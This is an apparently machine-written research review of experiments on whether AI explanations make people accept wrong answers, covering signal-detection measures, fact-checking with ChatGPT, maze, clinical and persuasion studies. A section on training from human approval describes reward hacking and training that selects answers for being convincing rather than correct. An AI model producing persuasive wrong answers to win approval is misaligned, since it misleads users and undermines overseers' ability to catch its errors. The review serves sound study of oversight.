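# Evidence that persuasive AI explanations make wrong answers harder for people to detect

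## What it means for an explanation to hide an error

An AI system can give reasons for its answer, such as highlighted words in a document, a short written argument, or a quotation from a source. Designers add these reasons partly to help people catch the system's mistakes. But reasons also make an answer more persuasive, so people may accept a wrong answer that they would have rejected without them. Researchers have tested this with many kinds of AI system. A related worry is that developers train language models partly on human approval, which can reward answers that sound right but are wrong.

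Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked people to judge factual claims. One claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees baseball team, ranks third in major-league history with 2,326 wins as a manager. The number of wins is right, but he ranks fifth. The summer 2023 version of ChatGPT had written a paragraph supporting the claim, which gave Torre's years with the Yankees, repeated the number of wins and cited Wikipedia for the third-place rank. Nothing in that paragraph would make a reader who doesn't know baseball records suspicious. Some participants believed it, even though in this part of the study they also saw a second paragraph that argued the other side and gave the correct rank.

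Explanations can also reveal an error. Another claim, that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, was true. ChatGPT answered that it was false, but its explanation named the Massachusetts town where Hughes died and the Bronx cemetery where he is buried. A participant noticed that the explanation agreed with the claim, and rejected the answer. Whether a study finds that explanations help or harm depends a good deal on what the researchers measure.

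### Acceptance, accuracy and discernment

Papers on this subject use overlapping terms, so this report uses the following definitions. The *evaluator* is the person who decides whether to accept an AI's answer. The *recommendation* is that answer without any reasons. The *explanation* is whatever the system shows in support of the recommendation. It may not reflect how the system reached the answer. For example, Si and colleagues told ChatGPT which side to argue in the paragraph on Torre. The *wrong-answer acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept. Some authors call this the false positive rate, and others measure it as overreliance. *Discernment* is how much more often evaluators accept right answers than wrong ones.

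Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. An evaluator who sees only the answers accepts 68 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. When she also sees explanations, she accepts 74 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. She decides correctly when she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so her accuracy is 80% both without explanations (68 + 12) and with them (74 + 6). But the share of wrong answers she accepts rises from 40% to 70%.

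A researcher who reported only overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations made no difference. The harm doesn't show up in the total because a gain of 7.5 percentage points on the 80 right answers adds six correct decisions, which offsets the six lost when accuracy falls by 30 points on the 20 wrong answers. Overall accuracy can even rise while people get worse at spotting errors. Si and colleagues found that explanations raised overall accuracy but lowered it on the claims that the explanations got wrong.

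The jump from 40% to 70% could mean that the evaluator became more willing to accept answers in general, or that she became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, built a framework around this distinction between how much people rely on an AI and how well they choose when to rely on it. In their example, an AI is right in 7 of 10 decisions and a person follows it in 7 of 10. If those are the same seven, the person's accuracy is 100%. If the person instead follows all three wrong recommendations and overrides three right ones, they still follow the AI seven times, but their accuracy is 40%.

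They also calculate the expected accuracy of a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If the AI is right with probability p and the person accepts a share A of its answers at random, expected accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)A. When the AI is right more than half the time, this rises with A, so people can become more accurate by accepting more answers without understanding them any better. With p = 80%, random acceptance at the evaluator's original rate (76 answers in 100) would give an accuracy of 65.6%, and at her later rate (88 in 100) it would give 72.8%. Her actual accuracy of 80% was therefore about 14 points better than random acceptance before she saw explanations and only about 7 points better afterwards.

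A more common way to separate the two changes comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people overseeing AI, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the formulas for accepting advice. Let H be the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts and F the share of wrong ones, and let z turn a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a normal curve. Then

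d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The quantity d′ measures how well the evaluator tells right answers from wrong ones, and c measures her general reluctance to accept answers, so a more negative c means she accepts them more readily. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical evaluator whose c changes by the same amount as in the example but whose d′ stays the same.

| | Recommendation alone | With explanation | Only willingness changes |
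|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 68 | 74 | about 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 | about 13 |
| Wrong-answer acceptance rate | 40% | 70% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Discernment (percentage points) | 45 | 22.5 | 32 |
| d′ | 1.29 | 0.92 | 1.29 |
| c | −0.39 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

On this reading, greater willingness to accept answers accounts for 23 points of the 30-point rise in wrong-answer acceptance, and poorer discrimination accounts for the other 7. Greater willingness alone would have raised accuracy to 83%, but the loss of discrimination cancelled that gain.

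The last column also shows a weakness of measuring discernment as the difference between two rates. Discernment drops from 45 points to 32 although the evaluator's ability, as measured by d′, has not changed. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, criticise studies in which people rate how believable news items are for the same reason. They modelled raters with a fixed ability to tell true news from fake, and found that the difference between the two average ratings more than doubled when the raters favoured the ends of a seven-point scale. They recommend signal-detection measures instead. Here, d′ is computed on the assumption of bell curves of equal width, which may not hold, but where a paper gives both H and F, a reader can check whether the two kinds of measure agree.

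Many researchers call every acceptance of a wrong answer overreliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this leads to contradictions. Teams of a person and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, yet researchers who use the usual count attribute most of the loss to people following it too much. People can't know in advance which answers are wrong, so even someone who sensibly follows a good adviser will sometimes accept a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who always chooses the option with the better odds. They divide the shortfall into a part that comes from following the AI too often or too seldom and a part that comes from following it on the wrong occasions. This division matters because different problems may need different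 remedies. They suggest that telling people how accurate the AI is may correct mistaken beliefs about its reliability, whereas people who do not process the evidence may need better incentives or a better display.

Studies also differ in which cases they count. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets on subjects including medical images, fake videos and online reviews, and computed their rates only over cases where the person would have disagreed with the AI. In those cases, people took wrong advice about 20% of the time. But the AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and people would have disagreed with it in only 13%. In the other 10%, they had made the same mistake themselves. Counting those shared mistakes as acceptances raises the rate to roughly 55%.

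### Four comparisons

Some apparent disagreements between studies arise because their authors compared different things.

The simplest study design compares people who have an AI's help with people who have none. It shows whether the AI's recommendation and explanation together are useful, but it cannot isolate the effect of the explanation. If the AI is more accurate than the people, they may improve by deferring to it without understanding anything. Unaided people also have no AI answer to accept, so the closest equivalent to a wrong-answer acceptance rate is how often they make the AI's mistake on their own.

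To learn what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare a recommendation that carries an explanation with the same recommendation alone, and report the results for right and wrong answers separately. An explanation would make no difference to the ideal decision-maker that Guo and colleagues describe, because a perfect reasoner could already work out anything in an explanation derived from the question and the recommendation. But an explanation can direct a real evaluator's attention towards an error or away from it. Berger and colleagues reanalysed 16 conditions with explanations and found no clear overall pattern in either d′ or c.

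Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, ran an experiment that allows both of these comparisons. They gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present. Some people worked unaided, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw a recommendation with an explanation. They calibrated the GPT-4 outputs to be right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. But compared with unaided people, the threshold (c) was 0.19 lower for those who saw a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. The explanation seems to add to the recommendation's influence, though the reported tests compare each aided group only with the unaided one, and the explanation came with cues about uncertainty. Also, c measures how readily people say a theme is present, which is not quite the same as how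 readily they accept the AI's answer.

A third group of studies compares misleading explanations with honest ones. A *misleading explanation* is one that a person or a model has written, on instruction, to support an answer known to be wrong. These studies show how far a well-made case for a false answer can move people, which is useful to know about a system that might be trying to mislead them, but not how often an ordinary system produces such a case. Honest explanations mostly accompany right answers, so if people do worse with misleading ones, part of the reason may be just that the answer was wrong. A researcher can rule that out only by showing other people the same wrong answer with an ordinary explanation or with none.

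Finally, researchers can compare a model before and after a course of training. Of the four designs, only this one directly addresses whether training makes errors harder to find. It is also the hardest to interpret, because training changes both the answers and the explanations. If a model learns to avoid blatant mistakes, its remaining errors will be subtle, and evaluators will miss a larger share of them even if its explanations are no more persuasive than before.

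### Training on human approval

This training is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then show people its responses to the same request, usually two at a time, and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which takes a request and a response and returns a single number. In the standard form, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ is the logistic function. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the probability is 88%. In the last step, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more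 likely.

People never see most of the responses in that last step. The reward model scores them instead, and Lambert calls its score at best a proxy for what developers want. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score without doing better at the intended task. Lambert also points out that the response a rater chooses is often just better than the alternative on the screen rather than correct, so both may be wrong. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which also includes training on problems where a program can check the answer, so developers don't have to rely on anyone's impression. RLHF still dominates the part that concerns style and human preference.

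According to a common intuition that Lambert describes, RLHF works well partly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Hopes for overseeing very capable systems depend on the same asymmetry, because a person who can check answers she could not produce can supervise a system that outperforms her. In some domains, checking is easier no matter who produced the answer. Someone who could never factor a large number can still multiply two proposed factors to see whether they are correct, and a persuasive explanation does not change the result. In other domains, the evaluator has to rely on the explanation, so checking is easier only if the explanation is an honest attempt to show her where the answer might fail.

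It weakens if some process has selected the output for being convincing. The evaluator who accepts 8 of 20 wrong answers when she sees no explanations has a 40% acceptance rate on a particular mixture of errors, some that she would nearly always catch and some that she would nearly always miss. A training process that rewards acceptance shifts the mixture towards the errors she misses. If the shift were complete, every wrong answer she saw would resemble those 8, and her acceptance rate for wrong answers would approach 100% with no change in her skill or effort. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the model aiming to deceive her, as long as her approval, or a reward model's imitation of it, determines which answers the model learns to give.

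## Experiments with classifiers that explain their predictions

Most of the early experiments used classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a few categories, such as positive and negative reviews. They usually explained a prediction by highlighting the words or image regions that had most influenced it. These systems were not trained on human approval, so their highlights had not been selected to be convincing. If people accept more wrong answers when they see such highlights, the cause must be how people use explanations, not what the model learned from human raters.

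### An AI no more accurate than its users

By 2020, several research teams had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in all these studies the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. People could therefore have become more accurate just by deferring to the AI more often. To prevent deference alone from raising accuracy, Bansal and colleagues chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person.

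The experiment involved 1,626 people recruited online for three tasks. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same with 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 practice questions for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, unaided people had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. They learned after every answer whether it was right, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. On the reviews, an extra bonus began at 90% accuracy, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

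One group in each task worked alone. A second saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw an explanation in one of three forms. The first form highlighted only the words that favoured the recommended answer. The second also highlighted the words that favoured the alternative, in another colour. The third, which Bansal and colleagues call adaptive, added the case for the alternative only when the AI's confidence was below its median. On the reviews, the highlights came from LIME, a program that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. One further group saw adaptive highlights that a researcher had picked by hand. No program could explain LSAT answers well, so a researcher wrote arguments of one or two sentences, including arguments for the wrong options.

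When people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they judged 88% correctly. That difference was not significant (p = 0.24), and neither were the corresponding differences on the book reviews (p = 0.22) and the LSAT (p = 0.64). No other form of explanation led to significantly higher accuracy than the confidence score alone.

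On the beer reviews and the LSAT, the net change was small because explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation regardless of whether it was correct. The evidence for these opposite effects is weaker than the evidence on overall accuracy. They show the effects in a chart with confidence intervals but report no significance tests for them. The AI also made only eight errors in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT. Everyone doing a given task saw the same errors, so a few unusual items could have produced the pattern.

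On the book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer explained did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and that the feedback taught them to trust it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of the LSAT participants.

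Participants' comments may also help explain why highlights did so little to expose errors. Across the tasks, 29 participants described using the explanations to read faster, and only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning. On the beer reviews, 53% of people found the hand-picked highlights useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, but people made no better decisions with the hand-picked ones. The adaptive display made people agree less often with low-confidence recommendations, but it did not significantly raise their accuracy. In each set of reviews, the AI made one of its eight errors with high confidence, and for that error the display showed only the explanation for the wrong answer.

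### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people in experiments like these had little reason to use the explanations. Judging whether a review is positive is easy without one, and reading an argument about an LSAT question takes about as much effort as answering it. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation should reduce the acceptance of wrong answers only when it makes checking much easier than the alternatives.

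Suppose an evaluator believes that the AI is wrong 20% of the time and that a check always reveals the right answer. If she earns 50 cents for a right answer, a check is worth 10 cents to her on average. If she earns one cent, a check is worth a fifth of a cent, and she will probably not bother. An explanation can make checking easier, but it can also make the AI seem more reliable. If it lowers her estimate of the error rate from 20% to 5%, the check that was worth 10 cents is worth only 2.5 cents to her.

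Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four exits, only one of them reachable. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. The small mazes were 10 squares wide, the medium ones 25 and the large ones 50. Some explanations traced the AI's route with a coloured line, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Others gave the route in words ("left, up, right"). A person can check the line by following it and looking for a crossed wall, but to check the text she has to match every word to a square in the maze without losing her place, which may be no easier than solving the maze.

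In the large mazes, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the recommendation. The line made no detectable difference in the small and medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted a benefit in the medium ones. In the medium and large mazes, people who saw the written directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line. Compared with the recommendation alone, the written directions made no detectable difference at any size, so the mere presence of an explanation does not seem to have raised trust here.

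The researchers then tried to make errors in the large mazes impossible to overlook. For 15 people, the line turned blue where it went through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer, though each person saw only about three. For another 16 people, the line stopped at the wall, and this was not clearly better than the ordinary line.

In another experiment, 114 participants accepted fewer wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. The line again reduced acceptance of wrong answers. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between solving a maze with the recommendation alone for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment until people had no preference between the two options. People would give up about 19 more credits for the line than for the written directions,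 and about 17 more for a line in a medium maze than in a small one.

The cost-benefit account fits these results well, but the mazes were a favourable test of it, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw that proved it was wrong. Highlighted words in a review show only which words influenced the model, and a model can respond to sensible words and still reach the wrong conclusion. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were ideal and that the results may not carry over to highlights that only partly explain a prediction.

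### When nobody can be sure of the answer

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found an apparently opposite result in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw a classifier's recommendation, and about half also saw LIME highlights. The highlights helped with easy decisions but not with hard ones.

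The two teams meant different things by difficulty. A large maze takes more work than a small one, but anyone patient enough can find the single correct exit. Zhang and colleagues were interested in cases where more work does not settle the matter, as with an ambiguous medical scan. They measured difficulty by how much unaided people disagreed. If a is the share of people who choose the most popular of the five answers, then

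difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

This gives 0 when everyone agrees, 0.5 when 60% of people choose the same profession, and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over all five.

They also took care not to count a mistake that people and the classifier both made as acceptance of the classifier's answer, the problem that Berger and colleagues' reanalysis exposed. The experiment included 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong. In a pilot test, the most common human answer to each one differed from the classifier's. Each participant saw five of these biographies with the classifier's answer, mixed with 14 that it got right.

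On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong answers than people without them. Both groups accepted more wrong answers as difficulty rose, but the increase was steeper with highlights, and on the hardest biographies the group with highlights accepted slightly more. The interaction between highlights and difficulty was significant for acceptance (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). The researchers also measured how far each group departed from unaided decisions at three levels of difficulty, and found no significant difference between the groups at any level. This is moderate evidence that the benefit of highlights fades as difficulty rises, but only weak evidence that they become harmful. Even on the easiest biographies, a wrong recommendation pulled people towards the wrong answer, with or without highlights.

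*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews earlier experiments and argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify that the answer is correct. This theory accounts for both findings. People can check a line drawn through a maze even when the maze is too large to solve comfortably, but highlighted words help them verify an answer only if they already have a firm answer to compare the words with. If a biography mentions both patients and students, for example, a reader can't determine from highlights on those words whether its subject is a physician or a professor.

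### Clinicians and biased models

Clinicians might be expected to check more carefully than online participants do, because they know their field and their mistakes can be grave. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

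The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six cases with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap over the X-ray that marked the regions the model had relied on. With a biased model, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The table gives the change in accuracy from the unaided baseline, in percentage points.

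| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Most of the harm came from the biased predictions themselves. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. There is no sign that they made the errors more persuasive. But the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI reviewable by clinicians, and that safeguard did not measurably work here. The heatmaps contained the relevant clue, but to use it, a clinician had to notice that the marked region was bone and not lung, and then realise that the model was responding to the patient's age.

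In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), clinicians choosing antidepressants picked the right treatment 35.7% of the time with no recommendation, and 26.2% of the time when they saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation based on the patient's features. Wrong recommendations with other kinds of explanation did not significantly lower accuracy. Some of the 9.5-point drop may be due to the wrong recommendation rather than its explanation, because the comparison is with no recommendation.

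Medical research offers few careful tests of what explanations add. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the regions that influenced the predictions raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

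### Wrong explanations for right answers

If people used explanations to judge answers, a bad explanation should make them doubt even a correct answer. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 160 people, in four groups of 40, who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked without help. The other three saw AI advice that was always correct, with either no explanation, a correct explanation, or an explanation that did not fit the advice, such as one that attributed Art Deco features to an Art Nouveau building. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help.

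| | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

People shown incorrect explanations did significantly worse during the task than people shown correct ones (p = 0.021), but not significantly worse than people who saw only the advice (p = 0.293). Explanations that contradicted the advice therefore did little to make these novices reject it, even though they could open a description of each style at any time. They seem to have based their trust on the answer rather than on the reasons given for it.

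Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that incorrect explanations damage people's ability to do the task later, but the evidence for this is weaker. On the final six buildings, the difference between the groups given correct and incorrect explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and the group given incorrect explanations still scored higher than the group that had never had any help. However, in written answers about what distinguishes the styles, people who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046). People who learn the wrong features this way could be less able to catch the AI's real mistakes later, though the experiment did not include any.

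### Later results and a doubt about the experiments

These systems are now old. Bansal and colleagues' review classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and Zhang and colleagues used a simple statistical model that counts words. But more recent experiments have found a similar pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an AI that combines several kinds of input and is right 75% of the time. Some people saw only its overall advice. Others also saw separate advice for each kind of input and an explanation in ordinary language. The second group followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.6%, compared with 56.2%).

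People became more willing to accept advice (the signal detection criterion, c, fell from −0.31 to −0.56) but hardly better at telling good advice from bad (sensitivity, d′, rose from about 0.31 to 0.38). Their overall accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because most of the advice was right, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of it.

Expertise gives people a little protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring, with and without AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong and showed only its label, the tutors made the wrong decision 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Written reasoning seems to have narrowed that gap, since the two groups did not differ significantly when they saw it. Highlights had no notable effect on overreliance.

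Berger and colleagues found no clear average effect when they pooled the 16 conditions they reanalysed. This may be because explanations help in some conditions and do harm in others, as the results above suggest. Many researchers also report only one of the two kinds of error needed for such a comparison. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counted 13 studies that measured overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, but only eight that measured how often people reject right advice.

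Very long studies may themselves encourage overreliance, so Zhang and colleagues kept theirs short. A person who has judged 40 reviews in a row for a few cents each may start accepting whatever the AI suggests, which a doctor with one patient might not do. Participants would then accept more wrong answers in every condition. This need not bias the comparison between people with and without explanations, but it could if tired participants stop reading the explanations, because a real benefit would not show up in the results.

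None of the experiments above directly tested the effect of length. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' first experiment, people solved half as many mazes in the large-maze condition as in the others, and the explanation helped only in that condition. The large mazes took longer, so total time was about the same. Difficulty still seems the more likely reason for the result, but fewer repetitions could also have contributed. Bansal and colleagues raise the related concern that their participants may have anchored on the AI's answer because they saw it before forming their own. Some designers counter this by making people think before they see the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing.

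### Which features predict harm or help

For five of these experiments, the table shows what an evaluator could check and the effect of adding the explanation when the AI was wrong.

| Experiment | What the evaluator could check | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, large mazes, line | Whether the line crosses a wall | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, large mazes, text | The same, by following each step | No difference |
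| Zhang and colleagues, easy biographies | Highlighted words, against a firm answer of her own | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Zhang and colleagues, hard biographies | Highlighted words, with no firm answer | No benefit |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews and LSAT | Words or an argument in favour of one answer | Lower accuracy, not tested for significance |
| Bansal and colleagues, book reviews | Words in favour of one answer, where most people could see the error anyway | Higher accuracy, not tested for significance |
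| Jabbour and colleagues | Whether the heatmap marks a relevant region | No significant difference |

An explanation is most useful when it shows a flaw that proves the answer wrong and that the evaluator can find with less effort than solving the problem. The ordinary line in the large mazes did this. The written directions contained the same flaw, but it was harder to find in a long list. The heatmaps were quick to read, but an odd-looking heatmap does not prove a diagnosis wrong, and recognizing one took some insight into how models fail.

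If an explanation contains no such flaw, the evaluator has to rely on what she already knows. Highlights then seem to help mainly with errors she could have caught by herself, and least with the ones she would otherwise miss. The risk of harm looks greatest when the answer is uncertain, the explanation presents only one side, and its reasons would look sensible whether or not the answer was right. Highlighted words come from the text the evaluator is reading, so they can make a wrong answer look sensible only by accident. A system that writes its own reasons has far more freedom to do this.

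## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A language model that writes its own explanation can select which facts to mention, arrange them into an argument and quote a source, accurately or not. In the experiments below, researchers asked a model for an answer with reasons and showed both to people. They did not tell the model to deceive. The explanation supported the model's answer in every condition except one, which presented arguments for both sides.

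### Checking facts with ChatGPT

Si and colleagues, whose study supplied the example about Joe Torre, recruited 80 people online and asked each to judge 20 claims, half true and half false. The claims were hard because other people had written them from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. Before ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) judged a claim, the researchers gave it ten paragraphs that a search program had found on Wikipedia. It judged about 78% of the claims correctly with these paragraphs and about 59.5% without them.

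One group of 16 people saw only the claims and judged 59% of them correctly. A second group read the ten Wikipedia paragraphs and reached 73%. A third read ChatGPT's short explanation, which included its verdict, and reached 74%. People took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs.

These totals combine claims that ChatGPT judged correctly with claims it got wrong, and the results for the two differ greatly. The last two columns of the table give d′ and c, calculated from the group averages. In this calculation, a participant who reached the same conclusion as ChatGPT counts as accepting its verdict, even if she had not seen it.

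| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

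When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than if they had tossed a coin. They accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts, while people with no help made the same mistakes 51% of the time. The readers' most common reasons for accepting them were that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia paragraphs, and that they knew nothing about the topic. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

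People with explanations were still better than unaided people at telling ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones, as measured by d′, probably because the explanations contained real information from Wikipedia. But they were also much more willing to accept ChatGPT's verdicts, whether right or wrong. People who read the Wikipedia paragraphs themselves gained at least as much in d′, and their willingness to accept verdicts changed far less. Each group made only about 70 judgements on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so small differences in d′ are weak evidence.

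The main comparison cannot show how much of the harm came from ChatGPT's reasons, because the explanations also included its verdict and no group saw the verdict alone. The word "false" might have misled people just as often without the reasons.

The two-sided arguments were meant to reduce the harm. They raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the other claims. Because ChatGPT was right much more often than it was wrong, these figures imply a lower overall accuracy, about 69% compared with 74% for the one-sided explanation. Since d′ was almost the same in both groups, the second argument seems to have made people warier without improving their judgment. However, this group also saw no single verdict, which could account for the whole change.

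A second argument helped participants most when it was obviously bad. For example, ChatGPT argued against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. It wrote that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicted the claim. It also treated proposals for future missions as evidence that a second spacecraft had already been there. In about 27% of the written comments analysed, participants said that both arguments ended up supporting the same answer, so they adopted it. In about 42%, they had chosen the side that seemed stronger, which is risky when a model can argue well for a false claim.

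Giving people the Wikipedia paragraphs along with the explanation did not solve the problem either. Their accuracy was 8 points higher than with the paragraphs alone when ChatGPT was right, which was not significant (p = 0.07), and 11 points lower when it was wrong. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they appear to have read the paragraphs.

Participants who overruled a wrong explanation usually did so because something in the explanation itself showed them it was wrong. In 41% of these cases, they had noticed that it contradicted itself, as in the example about Charles Evans Hughes. Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky listened to people think aloud while using a language model, and also identified inconsistencies as one of the features that affect how much people rely on its answers. If newer models contradict themselves less often than GPT-3.5, their remaining errors will more often lack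 the clue that these participants relied on most.

### The same prediction with and without an argument

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that does separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether a high-school student had passed a class, using a table of facts such as age, study time, absences and past failures. The other half predicted whether a person in census data earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time.

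A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o. It had received either a neutral request, a request for a persuasive style or a request for an extremely persuasive style. The researchers used only cases in which all three requests produced the same prediction, so the groups differed only in the explanation. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading difficulty, and they appeared word by word, partly so that people would read them. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

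Marusich and colleagues predicted in advance that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often, decide less accurately and judge their own accuracy less well. The results only partly supported this. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The ordinary persuasive style had a similar effect, but it was not statistically significant (p < 0.09), and the extreme style did not raise reliance further. Neither accuracy (p = 0.44) nor the match between people's confidence and their accuracy differed detectably between the groups.

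The extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants may not have found them convincing. People probably have some resistance to an obvious sales pitch. They have less reason to resist a calm, factual paragraph, which is what a language model normally writes when asked to explain an answer.

The result on errors came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. When people saw only the prediction, they followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding an explanation led them to follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues conclude that explanations may make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but they show this in a chart without a significance test.

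Accuracy could have stayed the same whether or not the explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose an explanation makes people follow the AI 5 percentage points more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, people gain 3.5 points of accuracy from the right predictions and lose 1.5 from the wrong ones. An experiment of this size could easily miss the net gain of 2 points. The gain could have been cancelled by a fall in discernment or hidden by chance.

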